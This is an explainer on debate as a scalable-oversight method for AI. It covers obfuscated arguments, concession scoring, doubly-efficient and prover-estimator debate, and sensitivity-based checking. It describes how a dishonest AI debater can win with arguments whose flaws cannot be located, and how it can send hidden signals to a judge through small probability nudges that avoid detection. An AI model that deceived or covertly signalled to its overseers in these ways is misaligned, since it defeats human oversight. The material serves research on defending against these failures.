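Alice doesn't need to know which of her statements are false, so Bob cannot learn it by reading her mind.

A version in formal logic makes it possible to count the false statements. Let $F$ be a false conclusion and $A$ a claim that has even odds of being true. Alice asserts "$A$" and "if $A$, then $F$". In logic, an if-then statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. Exactly one of Alice's statements is therefore false, the if-then statement if $A$ is true and "$A$" if it is not. A debater who knows nothing about $A$ cannot tell which. Barnes and Christiano show how to support each statement with two more, using a new claim with even odds each time, so that exactly one of the four is false. After seven rounds, only one of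 the 128 statements is false.

### The odds of finding one flaw

Suppose an argument has 100 steps, one of them is wrong, and nobody has any idea which. Checking one random step finds the flaw 1% of the time. Ten independent checks find it with probability $1 - 0.99^{10}$, or about 10%. The odds improve quickly if the argument has more flaws.

| Flawed steps out of 100 | One check | Ten checks | Fifty checks |
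|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% | 39% |
| 5 | 5% | 40% | 92% |
| 10 | 10% | 65% | 99% |

A debate that follows a single line of argument makes only one check. With the 128 statements, Bob has to choose between two branches seven times, and if he chooses at random, he reaches the false statement in an average of one debate out of 128. If he loses one point for each choice, a win would have to be worth more than 896 points for him to gain on average by guessing. If he knew where the flaw was, a win worth eight points would be enough.

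An unlimited Bob would examine every step and point the judge to the false one, so Alice's answer would lose. Obfuscation therefore leaves the ideal verdict unchanged, but it affects the trained verdict because a limited Bob has to guess which step is false. In the 100-step example, his refutation probability $b$ falls from 1 to 0.01. The bound then allows every answer to be false unless $\varepsilon$ is below half a percentage point.

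A patient judge can read every step of a hundred-step argument. Barnes and Christiano point out that anyone who can make that many checks can have both debaters write out their whole arguments, and doesn't need a clever debate. The problem is serious when there are far more steps than the debaters or the judge can check.

Larger lies are easier to catch. Barnes and colleagues consider debaters who can count the items in small ranges exactly but can only estimate larger totals, as in the prime-counting debate. Suppose Alice adds one to the count in each of 8 of the 1,024 smallest ranges, overstating the total by 8. Bob has to guess ten times in a row which half to challenge, and he reaches a range with an error 0.8% of the time. If she adds one to each of 512 ranges instead, overstating the total by 512, he catches her half the time.

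The claim is that training rewards limited debaters for *defensible answers*, which the available opponents cannot defeat before the judge, whether or not they are true. Defensible answers tend to be true when opponents can find the refutations of false ones. Otherwise, a debater gains little from being right. In the 100-step example with one check, even an honest Alice who never loses wins only one percentage point more often than a lying Alice. If the judge wrongly rejects more than 1% of true arguments, lying is the better strategy.

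### Why honest arguments look the same

A judge who could recognise obfuscated arguments could discount them. Barnes and Christiano looked for a sign that would identify such arguments and found none. They wrote out false arguments as trees of claims for three physics problems (about icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string) and compared them with partial trees for true answers.

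Length and fragility did not distinguish the false arguments from the honest ones, which were also long and could also be ruined by one mistake. An honest argument tree could contain about 30 claims when less than half of it had been worked out. An obfuscated argument does not reflect how the debater reached the conclusion, but an honest expert's argument may not either, because experts often rely on intuition and shortcuts and have to replace them with a long explicit argument that a layperson can follow.

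Bob could also try to convince the judge that mistakes are hard to find in arguments like Alice's. A reader suggested a separate debate on that question. According to the reply under the post, this is the obvious next step but probably not enough. A physicist may distrust an approach only because similar approaches have made other problems messy, and that kind of reason is hard to prove to a judge.

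Honest arguments also require very precise judges. In the honest trees, debaters attached probabilities to their claims, and the largest disagreement about any final claim was between roughly 100% and 96%. A judge who mistakenly rejects one true claim in twenty would on average score the 96% estimate as more accurate. Barnes and Christiano estimate that judges would often need to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side, a requirement they consider probably unreasonable.

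Nobody knows how often debaters could do this in practice. Barnes and Christiano say that, as far as they can tell, such arguments can be constructed for all the physics questions they studied. But in an interview with Filan (2021), Barnes said that the team had not "robustly experimentally shown" this. The team had written a number of the arguments and judged by eye that they would work, but had not systematically asked other experts to look for the flaws. An expert who had not written the argument might have found some. Barnes was still pessimistic. In mechanics she could sometimes sense that an argument was fishy, but in quantum physics she would have had no idea. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) repeats that an opponent can do no better than guess, and says that the search for a remedy is an active area of research.

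If the problem is general, debate loses most of its theoretical advantage. The PSPACE theorem of Irving and colleagues assumes unlimited debaters. So does the extension that reaches a larger class, NEXP, by questioning saved copies of an opponent. Barnes and Christiano think that if debaters are limited to polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in the class MA. For these, a single debater can write out a complete proof that the judge can check quickly with the help of random choices, so a second debater adds very little.

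According to the post, many important decisions have no proof that a layperson can verify step by step. An expert can be justified in being 90% confident of an answer without being able to write such a proof in a reasonable time. The post proposes two ways forward. One is to find a restricted class of arguments in which debaters can reliably locate flaws, and later debate protocols attempt this. The other is to find reasons to trust what a model has learned from data without having it argue for each conclusion.

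### Two directions of error

When debaters are limited, whether a falsehood wins depends on how the judge treats an argument that nobody has refuted or fully verified. In the OpenAI debates, an argument counted as correct if the opponent could not show a flaw, so Alice's obfuscated falsehoods won. If an argument instead loses unless the judge has verified it, her falsehoods lose, but so do true answers whose proofs are too long to check.

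Suppose Alice makes a 100-step argument on each of 100 questions. Half of the arguments are sound and half contain one flaw each. The judge checks ten different steps of each argument.

| Rule | True answers rejected | False answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| An unrefuted argument wins | 0 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| An unverified argument loses | 50 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

A judge who weighs the evidence instead of following a fixed rule does hardly any better. If the judge initially gives an argument a 50% chance of containing a flaw, ten checks that find no flaw lower that only to 47%.

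On a yes-or-no question, rejecting the true answer means accepting the false one. Which false answers win depends on the judge's rule and on which side has the harder search. Suppose the question is whether a program has a security hole. If it has one that nobody can find, "no" is false but nobody can refute it. If it has none, "no" is true, and an opponent who claims otherwise has nothing to show the judge. A judge who accepts "no" until somebody produces a hole will therefore be wrong only about programs with hidden holes, while one who demands a proof of security will be wrong only about secure programs that nobody can prove secure. Barnes and colleagues describe the abstract version of this problem, in which the honest debater knows that an object with a certain property exists but cannot find it. True answers can also lose in the short debates that Kovařík and Carey analyse, if they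 need longer arguments than the time allows.

The judge could instead declare a draw whenever the debate is inconclusive. Barnes told Filan that the team worried as much about dishonest debaters forcing a draw as about them winning, because debates that always end in a draw are unusable. If Alice can force a draw with any answer, training gives her no reason to prefer a true one.

### Rewarding a debater who concedes

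Part of the problem is that a losing debater has a strong incentive to keep arguing. In the forum post *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, the researcher Abram Demski proposes rewarding debaters so that a losing debater does better by conceding. Demski wanted a case for debate that did not depend on *factored cognition*, the idea that people can answer a hard question by breaking it into small ones. He assumes instead that every bad argument has a *defeater*, an explanation that would show a person what is wrong with it.

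In Demski's game, one debater makes a proposal, and then the two take turns. The judge evaluates each new statement as if nobody would answer it. A debater who seems to defeat the previous statement gets 1 point, and the opponent loses 2. A debater who concedes gets 0. The points accumulate, so a debater who has already lost points still has a reason to stop lying.

The loss has to be larger than the gain. Suppose a beaten debater considers a dishonest comeback. The debate ends right afterwards with probability $p$, and if it continues, the opponent refutes the comeback with probability $r$. The average payoff from lying is then

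$$1 - 2r(1 - p),$$

compared with 0 for conceding. If a defeat cost only 1 point, lying would pay whenever the debate might end before the refutation. With a cost of 2 points, it pays only if the opponent gets to refute the lie less than half the time.

This does not solve the problem of obfuscated arguments. If the opponent finds the flaw 10% of the time and the debate is unlikely to end early, a dishonest comeback earns about 0.8 points on average. A larger penalty would discourage such comebacks, but also discourage honest debaters from objecting whenever a dishonest reply might defeat them.

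Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, raised this second difficulty in the comments. If the first debater lies, the second may concede at once, because it could lose 2 points if it objects honestly and the first debater answers with another lie. Others objected to abandoning the zero-sum rule, and one commenter cited the standard worry that debaters would collude. Demski replied that this treats the training process too much like a person, and that a model trained only on the immediate reward for each statement would not learn to cooperate. He also acknowledged that honest debaters would concede too early to get much practice at refuting lies.

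Shah and Demski also disagreed about how much debate relies on training to find the true equilibrium. Shah said that ordinary debate requires only that a tree of sub-questions exists in which a person could verify each step, and that the debaters can find it. People don't have to break down the question themselves. In Demski's version, the judge must also accept that an argument has no defeater when the opponent concedes. Shah felt that this relied more on finding the equilibrium, though he granted that the formal assumption was the same. Demski answered that a debater needs only a defeater that works, not the best one. Shah accepted the correction but thought it made little difference.

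A concession shows that no defeater exists only if the opponent is perfect. A limited opponent's concession shows just that it did not find a defeater worth using, so how much the judge trusts that concession matters a great deal. Barnes told Filan that transcripts of ordinary debates depend on the opponent's skill in the same way.

Shah also argued that honesty wins in an ordinary debate of unlimited length, because the opponent has to challenge one sub-claim after another until the judge can verify one. Demski objected that the opponent could build its own endless argument, for example by claiming that 2 + 2 is 5 because 2 + 3 is 6, and supporting each further sum with the next. If the debate can end at any time, the honest side may never reach the contradiction. Shah suggested exploring both debaters' arguments in parallel, which would take twice as much work.

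His most general objection was that if every argument has a defeater, including the honest ones, no scoring rule can make honesty the only equilibrium. Nothing in the game would distinguish true statements from false ones. Demski accepted this and added a note to his post conceding that he had given little reason to prefer his scoring. He still thought that misleading counterarguments might be harder to find than honest ones during training. A model that had learned to debate honestly might then stay honest, because a small change would make it lie badly and lose. But he recognised that this was a claim about training rather than equilibria, and that it would be hard to gain confidence in its assumptions.

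## Doubly-efficient debate, which limits the target to what an honest debater can compute

Obfuscated arguments win when an honest opponent lacks the computing power to find the flaw. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) addresses this by narrowing debate's goal to questions that an honest debater has enough computing power to answer. On those questions, the honest debater must have a strategy that wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

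Earlier theory gave the honest debater unlimited computing power too. In the conference version of the paper, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) point out that a protocol could then look sound even if an honest language model could win only by searching through every possible solution. "Doubly" means that both the honest debater and the judge must be efficient. The term comes from research on checking an untrusted computer's work in much less time than the work takes.

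### Human judgment as an oracle

The motivating example is a language model that drafts contracts. Misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars, so every passage matters. But paying lawyers to read every contract the model writes during training would cost far too much.

In complexity theory, an *oracle* is a black box that answers a question in a single step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat human judgment as an oracle that answers small yes-or-no questions, such as whether a study has a clear methodological flaw. The debaters argue about the result of a procedure, which is a list of instructions that may include questions to the oracle. For example, a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn might write instructions to search the literature, drop studies with clear flaws, keep only randomised trials that measured final exam results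 after at least six weeks, and combine the results statistically.

When a debater consults the oracle, the model predicts what people would say, using what it has learned about human judgment, but when the judge consults it, real people answer. Only the judge's questions take up human time, so the debaters can make millions of predictions without using more of it. The theory does not assume that debaters report their predictions honestly.

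In this scheme the debate continues after training, but without real people. The user accepts Alice's output unless Bob points out a flaw.

The judge needs two competing debaters. In classical theory, a single untrusted prover can convince a fast judge of any truth in PSPACE, but the proof works by turning the question into algebra. Nobody can turn a person's judgment into algebra, and the theorem can fail when the answer depends on a black box. With two competing debaters, the judge can again verify long computations that depend on a black box.

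### Checking a single step

If people always give the same answer to the same question, the protocol has three steps.

1. Alice writes out every step of the procedure, including her predictions of what people would say.
2. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge reads that step and the earlier results it depends on, and asks people at most one question. Alice wins if the step is correct, and Bob wins if it is not.

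Alice can defend a right answer by carrying out the procedure once and recording each step, since every step will pass a check. If her answer is wrong, at least one step doesn't follow from the earlier ones, and Bob can find it by carrying out the procedure himself. He has enough computing power to check every step, so he doesn't have to guess. Extra computing power doesn't help a dishonest debater, because it can't make an incorrect step correct.

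The protocol relies on *cross-examination*, which means that the judge may read only selected parts of the debate, and that the judge and debaters may question independent copies of either debater. With a language model, this only requires removing earlier messages from its input.

Without cross-examination, Alice and Bob can repeatedly halve the procedure, as in the prime-counting debate. Alice states everything in the computation's memory at each midpoint. A procedure of a million steps takes about 20 halvings. People still answer only a fixed number of questions, but the judge has to read a full copy of the memory in each round.

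The table gives the bounds without constant factors. $T$ is the number of steps in the procedure, $S$ is the size of its memory and $l$ is the length of a question to the oracle. $K$ measures how sensitive the procedure is to small changes in people's answers.

| Protocol | Honest debater's time | Judge's time | Questions to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed judgments, halving | $T \log T$ | $S \log T$ | constant |
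| Fixed judgments, cross-examination | $T \log T$ | $l \log T$ | constant |
| Varying judgments, cross-examination | $K^2 T \log T$ | $K^2 + l \log T$ | $K^2$ |

Carrying out a million-step procedure with real people could require up to a million human judgments, but a debate with fixed judgments and cross-examination requires only one. An honest debater does somewhat more work than the procedure itself requires, because keeping track of its place adds a factor of $\log T$.

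If the debaters can carry out these strategies, the risk of honesty $a$ is 0 and the refutation probability $b$ is 1. The earlier upper bound on the share of false answers, $(a + 2\varepsilon)/b$, then becomes $2\varepsilon$, which is 2% when $\varepsilon = 0.01$.

### When people disagree

Careful readers may disagree about whether a study has a clear flaw, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also analyse an oracle whose answers vary randomly. With this oracle, a procedure settles a question if it returns "yes" more than two thirds of the time when the right answer is "yes", and less than one third of the time when the right answer is "no". Alice argues for "yes", and at each step the debaters do the following.

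1. Alice states the probability that the result of the step is "yes".
2. Each debater supplies a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two numbers and drop any whole part. If the result is no larger than Alice's probability, they record a "yes".
3. Bob may stop the debate if he thinks her probability is wrong. The judge then puts the question to many people. Alice wins if the share who say yes is close enough to her figure, and otherwise Bob wins.

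If Bob never stops the debate, the last recorded answer decides it.

Suppose Alice says there is a 75% chance that a reader would find a clear flaw in a caffeine study. The debaters supply 0.62 and 0.55, add them to get 1.17, and drop the whole-number part to get 0.17. Because 0.17 is below 0.75, they record a flaw. Each number comes from a copy of a debater that has not seen the other number. If either number is truly random, the result is also random, and a dishonest debater cannot steer it.

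The judge can't measure a probability exactly, so Alice can make small errors without being caught. Whether they add up to a wrong verdict depends on the procedure. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore use a *Lipschitz condition* to limit their effect. A procedure is $K$-Lipschitz if changing the probability of every oracle answer by at most $\delta$ changes the probability of the final answer by less than $K\delta$.

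For example, suppose a procedure asks 1,000 separate questions and combines the answers.

| Rule for a final "yes" | Chance of "yes" on each question | Chance of a final "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 answers are "yes" | 99.99% | 90% |
| All 1,000 answers are "yes" | 99.89% | 33% |
| More than half are "yes" | 90% | almost 100% |
| More than half are "yes" | 89.9% | almost 100% |

Under the first rule, changing the chance of "yes" on each question by a tenth of a percentage point reverses the verdict. To catch Alice, the judge would have to tell 99.89% from 99.99%, or notice that 11 people in 10,000 say "no" where she predicted one. $K$ is more than 500 in this case, compared with less than 3 under the majority rule with a 90% chance of "yes" on each question.

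The number of human judgments grows with $K^2$. For some procedures $K is about as large as $T$, and debate then takes more human time than carrying out the procedure with real people. The theorem guarantees a saving in human time only when $K$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt{T}$.

For a procedure with $K = 1$, the protocol as written requires the judge to test the disputed step to within 1/600, which takes about 20 million ratings. This number stays the same however long the procedure is, but it is far too many to collect for one training example. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also checked the theorem, with different constants, in Lean 4, a program that verifies proofs. A looser test would need far fewer ratings but would let larger errors through. For example, about 290 ratings are enough to measure a share near 75% to within five percentage points at 95% confidence.

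The honest side is guaranteed to win only 60% of these debates. With $a = 0.4$, $b = 0.6$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the earlier bound allows up to 70% of answers to be false. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that repeating the debate helps. If the side that wins most of 101 debates on the same question is declared the winner, the honest side wins about 98% of the time, and the bound on false answers falls to about 4%.

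### The new target

Doubly-efficient debate defines the correct answer as the output of a specified procedure that is short enough for a debater to carry out and whose every step people could check. In the forum post *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, Brown-Cohen and Irving describe the aim as giving a model the same incentives in training that unlimited human judgment would.

This answer may still be false. In the caffeine example, the target is the result the plan gives when people answer every question in it, which may differ from caffeine's real effect. If researchers tend not to publish studies that find no effect, and the plan searches only published work, two honest debaters will agree on an exaggerated result.

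Alice may also propose the plan herself, in which case the procedure is to check her justification and carry out the plan. This covers questions where a solution is hard to find but people could verify one given enough time. The theorem assumes that the honest debater already has the solution, and doesn't count the computation needed to find it.

Unlimited debaters could settle any question in PSPACE, but most of these questions have no known procedure of feasible length, so they fall outside the new target. One example is the exact number of primes below $2^{200}$. A standard formula can feasibly estimate that number, though, and a debate can settle what the formula gives. Debaters can then honestly defend the result as an estimate without claiming to know all 59 digits of the exact number.

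The restriction also excludes many ordinary questions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say a key requirement is that the debaters can write out reasoning that people could in principle check in full. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that much AI alignment research consists of tasks without clear criteria for success, on which human judgment is systematically flawed. They add that debate may not work on such tasks because it has no good way to combine correlated evidence. Ten studies that rely on the same flawed dataset are much weaker evidence than ten independent ones. A procedure for weighing them would have to specify how much weaker, and people would have to be able to check the result.

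### When the oracle is wrong

An oracle with random answers can represent people who disagree, but not people who mostly make the same mistake. If 90% of readers overlook a flaw, Alice should predict that they will, and the judge will confirm her prediction. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that evaluators' biases can cause systematic errors of this kind.

The UK AISI forum post *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* offers a partial remedy for when people are wrong on a small share of questions and nobody knows which ones. Bob may replace the oracle's answers on any set of questions no larger than that share. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice wins only if her argument survives any such replacement. The post expresses uncertainty about what happens when their computing power is limited.

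The remedy also depends on which questions the share is measured on. Suppose people are wrong on 1% of the questions they normally meet. Trained debaters could ask the judge very unusual questions, most of them from that 1%. Developers can record which questions come up in debates, but they would still have to assume that people rarely get those questions wrong. One commenter asked how anyone could test this assumption on questions without known answers. According to a reply, larger teams of experts with more time could sometimes provide better answers for comparison.

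Debaters also have to predict human judgment very accurately. With $K = 1$ and the constants as written, an honest Alice has to predict the share of people who would say yes to within about a sixth of a percentage point at every step. If she is off by one percentage point at any step, Bob can stop the debate there and will probably win. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they may be assuming too much of the debaters, and leave open whether approximate predictions would be enough.

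### What a correct verdict leaves open

The theorems show that the honest side has a winning strategy it can compute, but not that training will find it. The strategy guarantees the honest side a minimum chance of winning against any opponent, so debaters at an equilibrium will usually produce the right verdict. But self-play may never reach an equilibrium, as its difficulty with Nim suggests. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* likewise warns that a model trained with such a protocol may not behave exactly as intended.

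Even when the verdict is correct, Alice can also send the judge other information through small changes to her probabilities. Holland and colleagues analyse such changes in the protocol for varying judgments. They use the term *task-admissible latent optimisation* for a debater's pursuit of a second goal while still doing well enough at the first.

Suppose the debate is about whether a bridge is unsafe, and Alice also wants to suggest that neglected maintenance caused the damage. She can choose accurate evidence that points to neglect. In the mathematical version, she adds a small amount $\Delta$ to every probability to send the bit 1 and subtracts it to send −1.

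Holland and colleagues prove that if $\Delta$ is below $1/(16d)$, where $d$ is about $150K$, an honest Bob almost never has grounds to object. If the procedure returns "yes" 80% of the time, Alice wins between 78.7% and 81.3% of debates despite her nudges. The information the judge receives grows at least in proportion to $\Delta^2 T$, until the judge knows a constant share of what there is to learn. With $K = 1$, the largest nudge the theorem covers is 1/2,400, and $\Delta^2 T$ reaches 1 after about 5.8 million steps. This figure is only a rough guide to the scale, because the theorem gives a rate of growth. The theorem also assumes that every probability lies between 1% and 99%, because a nearly certain step leaves little room for a nudge.

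Alice can also signal through her choice between correct answers. In another of their examples, a procedure must find any marked entry in a long list. If it looks slightly more often in one half of the list when a hidden bit is 1, the entry it returns carries information about that bit, even though that entry is always marked.

As a remedy, Holland and colleagues propose letting Bob object to the average error over the last $W$ steps. The judge can then detect a steady nudge of $1/(d\sqrt{W})$ or more. Detecting the nudge of 1/2,400 takes a window of 256 steps, and detecting one a quarter of that size takes 4,096. If Alice used a detectable nudge, she would win at most one debate in 150, while an honest debater with a true claim would still win at least 60%. But the check covers only the average, so nudges that cancel out within the window would pass, and a reader who knew their pattern could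 still decode them.

### Procedures too long to write out

An AI system may answer a question quickly even though a version of its reasoning that people could check would be far too long. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers a model that has learned an efficient shortcut from its training data. Checking the shortcut might require going through as much material as the whole training set contains. Human judgment and the model's reasoning are both computations, so in theory one can imitate the other with only a polynomial slowdown, but a polynomial such as $n^{100}$ is far too large in practice.

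Brown-Cohen and Irving therefore add a second oracle for what the AI systems themselves can judge. It can answer some questions that people can't, and it may reply "I don't know". A debate could then proceed in stages. Suppose Alice's argument has 1,000 steps that only an AI can judge, and each of them expands into 1,000 steps that people can judge. Writing out every expansion would take a million steps. But Alice could write the 1,000 AI-judged steps, let Bob pick one, and expand only that one, which takes 2,000 steps in total.

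Obfuscated arguments become a problem again here, because Alice can claim to know the results of steps that neither debater can judge. If one result is wrong and nobody knows which, Bob would have to examine all 1,000 expansions, and the protocol would no longer reduce the work.

Brown-Cohen and Irving suggest that Bob could test whether Alice has the ability she claims. Suppose she says that a huge number has no prime factor in any of a long list of ranges. Bob multiplies two large primes of his own and asks a fresh copy of Alice about the product. He knows its factors, so he can prove her wrong if she claims there are none.

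For this to work, Bob must be able to make problems that he can solve and that Alice can't tell from the real ones. That isn't always possible. For example, a cryptographic hash function scrambles its input in a way that is very hard to reverse, so Bob can't make a solved example if the problem is to find an input that gives one fixed output. If the output may vary, he can choose an input, compute its output and use that output as the problem.

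A commenter also asked why the copy of Alice couldn't say she didn't know. One author replied that her ignorance would count against her only if Bob's problem was demonstrably as hard as the original, and that they didn't know how to make this work. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras instead limit the target to arguments whose conclusions survive small errors in their sub-claims.

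## Prover-estimator and sensitivity-based debate, which limit the target to robust arguments

In the recursive debates described so far, Bob has to point to the false step in an obfuscated argument, even if nobody can find it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* gives him the easier task of estimating how likely each step is to be true. Alice then has to show that one of his estimates is wrong.

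### Betting against an estimate

Alice plays the *prover* and Bob the *estimator*. The debate goes as follows.

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob states how likely the answer is to be yes. A random draw at Bob's probability gives a yes or a no, and Alice gets a small reward if it matches her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right.
3. She splits the claim into sub-claims. A rule that everyone accepted beforehand says whether the claim is true, given the answers to the sub-claims.
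4. Bob gives each sub-claim a probability, which may depend on how the earlier ones came out. A random draw settles each one at that probability.
5. The rule turns these results into a verdict on the claim, which settles Alice's bet from step 2.
6. Alice picks one sub-claim, and the debate returns to step 2 with that sub-claim and Bob's probability for it.
7. In the last round, people judge the remaining claim directly, and their verdict settles the last bet.

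Suppose Bob gives a claim probability $p$ and Alice says this is too low. She gains $1-p$ if the claim comes out true and loses $p$ if false. If she says $p$ is too high, the signs are reversed. If she says it is about right, she gets nothing. Each round multiplies these amounts by a stake that rises as the debate goes on. Bob loses whatever Alice gains.

For example, suppose a debate splits a claim once into ten sub-claims, all of which must be true for the claim to hold. The stakes are 0.01 for the opening reward, 0.1 for the first bet and 1 for the last. Alice's claim is false because one sub-claim is false, but neither debater knows which. Bob says that the claim is certainly false, that exactly one sub-claim is false, and that each is equally likely to be the false one. This gives every sub-claim a 90% chance of being true, and his estimates are consistent with one another. Alice can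 only bet at random. If she says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the tenth time, which averages to zero.

| Alice's claim | Bob's estimates | Opening reward | First bet | Last bet | Alice's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | The claim and all ten sub-claims are certain | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| True | The claim is false and one unknown sub-claim is to blame | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
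| False, and nobody knows where the flaw is | The claim is false and one unknown sub-claim is to blame | 0 | 0 | 0 on average | 0 |
| False, and only Alice knows where the flaw is | The claim is false and one unknown sub-claim is to blame | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

When the claim is true, Bob loses less by admitting it. When the claim is false and nobody can find the flaw, Alice earns nothing, so she would have done better to give the right answer.

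In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, the forum post that announced the protocol, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) compare the third row to reviewing a program with all its logic in one giant function. The function is probably full of bugs, and the reviewer can refuse to trust it even though neither the reviewer nor the program's author could say where the bugs are.

This fails in the last row, where Alice knows which sub-claim is false. She bets on a true one and earns ten times as much as an honest prover facing an honest estimator. When a reader of the post asked about this case, Irving replied that the theory gives both debaters the same heuristics, as when they are copies of one model, and that Bob might also read Alice's thoughts or her context. He agreed that the argument fails if Alice is a stronger or very different model.

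Real arguments are less symmetrical than this example, so Bob's estimates are harder to construct. The proof starts with equal probabilities for every combination of answers, then repeatedly corrects any difference from the truth that Alice could detect. After a limited number of corrections, she can no longer tell the estimates from the truth on average. Nobody can run this procedure, because each correction requires the true answers. It shows only that a suitable program for Bob exists and is not much larger than Alice's. Even this result requires splitting each claim into only a few sub-claims, because Bob needs a probability for every combination of answers. Ten sub-claims have 1,024 combinations, and thirty have more than a billion.

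### When an honest prover can win

An honest Alice needs an argument that meets two conditions. The first is *provability*, which means she can correctly answer every sub-claim that might come up. Irving explained in the comments that this condition is necessary because rewriting a question in algebraic form can give it plenty of independent evidence, but this doesn't help if Alice can't evaluate any of it.

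The second condition is stability, which limits how much errors grow between the sub-claims and the claim. An argument is *$\rho$-stable* if, whenever Bob's estimate of each sub-claim is within $\delta$ of the truth, his implied estimate of the claim is within $\rho\delta$. The ten-part argument has $\rho = 10$, because Bob can be wrong by 10 percentage points on each part and by 100 on the claim.

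The first version of the paper required errors to shrink at every split. Brown-Cohen and Irving's example was an argument whose claim is 95% likely when each sub-claim is 90% likely. A corrected version from July 2026 allows errors to grow. Requiring them to shrink is too strict. If Bob says there is a 10% chance that all the sub-claims are false together, each of his estimates is off by 10 points, and so is his estimate of the claim, no matter how much evidence there is.

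The stakes compensate for this growth. Bob can hide a large error about the claim by spreading it over sub-claims, where each error may be up to $\rho$ times smaller, so the stake in each round is $\rho$ times the previous one. If an argument is more fragile than the stakes allow for, an honest Alice gets too little credit. Suppose the stakes only double each round (0.25, 0.5 and 1) and the claim needs a thousand sub-claims to be true. Bob can limit her credit to 0.001 by blaming one unknown sub-claim. An Alice with an obfuscated falsehood gets 0, so the two would be hard to tell apart in training.

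Instability therefore makes the protocol less useful but not less safe, because an honest Bob can still deny any reward to a false argument, whether or not it is stable.

### What the equilibrium guarantees

Bob's winning strategy depends on how Alice plays, so the guarantee concerns a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which Alice commits to a strategy first and Bob plays his best response to it. Let $\eta$ be a small error rate and $d$ the number of splits. If almost all questions have provable and stable arguments, and the debaters are within $\eta/\rho^{d+1}$ of such an equilibrium, Alice answers more than a fraction $1-5\eta$ of questions correctly.

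With $\rho = 4$, three splits and $\eta = 0.01$, she is right on more than 95% of questions. But the debaters have to come within about 0.00004 of the best possible payoff, in a game whose last bet can be worth up to 1. The margin is this small because a lie lowers a debater's payoff only slightly, here by about $1/\rho^{d+1}$, as it does when the refutation probability is small.

The guarantee is also only an average over the questions used in training, so the remaining errors may be concentrated in one kind.

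*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests that developers could tell from Alice's average payoff whether training had worked, since that payoff falls below a known threshold if she has no suitable arguments. This test is reliable only when Bob is playing close to his best, because Alice could earn a high payoff with false answers against a weak Bob. The paper therefore recommends updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she always learns against an opponent who has adapted to her.

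Alice can also beat Bob by exploiting inconsistencies in human judgment. A commenter pointed out that Bob's estimates have to agree with one another and with the final human verdict. If people tend to rate positive-sounding claims as probable, Alice can choose sub-claims on which their judgments contradict each other, so Bob must be wrong somewhere. Irving called systematic bias a big issue and said it could spoil even an exhaustive examination of every branch of the argument, a process that debate only tries to speed up.

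### Checking one paper out of 99

In October 2026, Li, Xun, Chen and Brown-Cohen published a simpler protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. Bob again chooses the next sub-claim, as in the original recursive debates, but at random. He may also reject Alice's argument outright if it is too fragile for a random choice to work.

Their example is an AI agent that does social science research. Suppose Alice claims that a statistical assumption is justified, and everyone agrees it is justified if most of the 99 published papers on the subject are correct and support it. Alice says that 66 of them do. If the assumption is not justified, at most 49 do, so she is wrong about at least 17 of her 66. Bob picks one of the 66 at random and catches her with probability at least 17/66, or about one in four.

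If she says that only 50 papers support her, a single false one is enough to reverse the conclusion, and a random check may catch her only one time in 50.

| Papers Alice claims | Fewest that must be false if she is wrong | Chance that one check catches her | Sensitivity $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 50 |
| 55 | 6 | 11% | 9.2 |
| 66 | 17 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 80 | 31 | 39% | 2.6 |
| 99 | 50 | 51% | 2.0 |

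The last column is the *fractional block sensitivity* of Alice's argument. For a simple majority it is one divided by the chance of catching her. The general definition also covers arguments in which some sub-claims matter more than others. Call a set of sub-claims a *sensitive block* if reversing Alice's answers to all of them would reverse her conclusion. Give each sub-claim $i$ a weight $t_i \ge 0$ so that the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest total weight that achieves this:

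$$\rho = \min \sum_i t_i \quad \text{such that} \quad \sum_{i \in B} t_i \ge 1 \ \text{ for every sensitive block } B.$$

Bob then picks sub-claim $i$ with probability $t_i/\rho$. If Alice's conclusion is false, the sub-claims she answered wrongly form a sensitive block, since correcting them would reverse the conclusion. Their weights add up to at least 1, so Bob picks one of them with probability at least $1/\rho$.

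For example, suppose a conclusion requires one key study and at least two of three minor ones to be right, and Alice says all four are right. The key study is a sensitive block by itself, and so is any pair of minor studies. The best weights are 1 for the key study and ½ for each minor one, which gives $\rho = 2.5$. Bob checks the key study 40% of the time and each minor study 20% of the time. He has at least a 40% chance of catching a false conclusion, whichever studies Alice has misreported.

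This $\rho$ is also the factor in the corrected definition of stability. It describes how easily small errors spread over the sub-claims can overturn the conclusion.

The full protocol repeats the check at several levels.

1. Alice gives her answer.
2. She splits the current claim into sub-claims and answers each of them. Her answers must imply the claim, or she loses.
3. Bob computes $\rho$ for this split. If it is above an agreed limit, Alice loses.
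4. Otherwise Bob picks a sub-claim with the probabilities above, and the debate returns to step 2 with that sub-claim.
5. After $d$ splits, people judge the last sub-claim. Alice wins if they agree with her answer.

### Repeating the check

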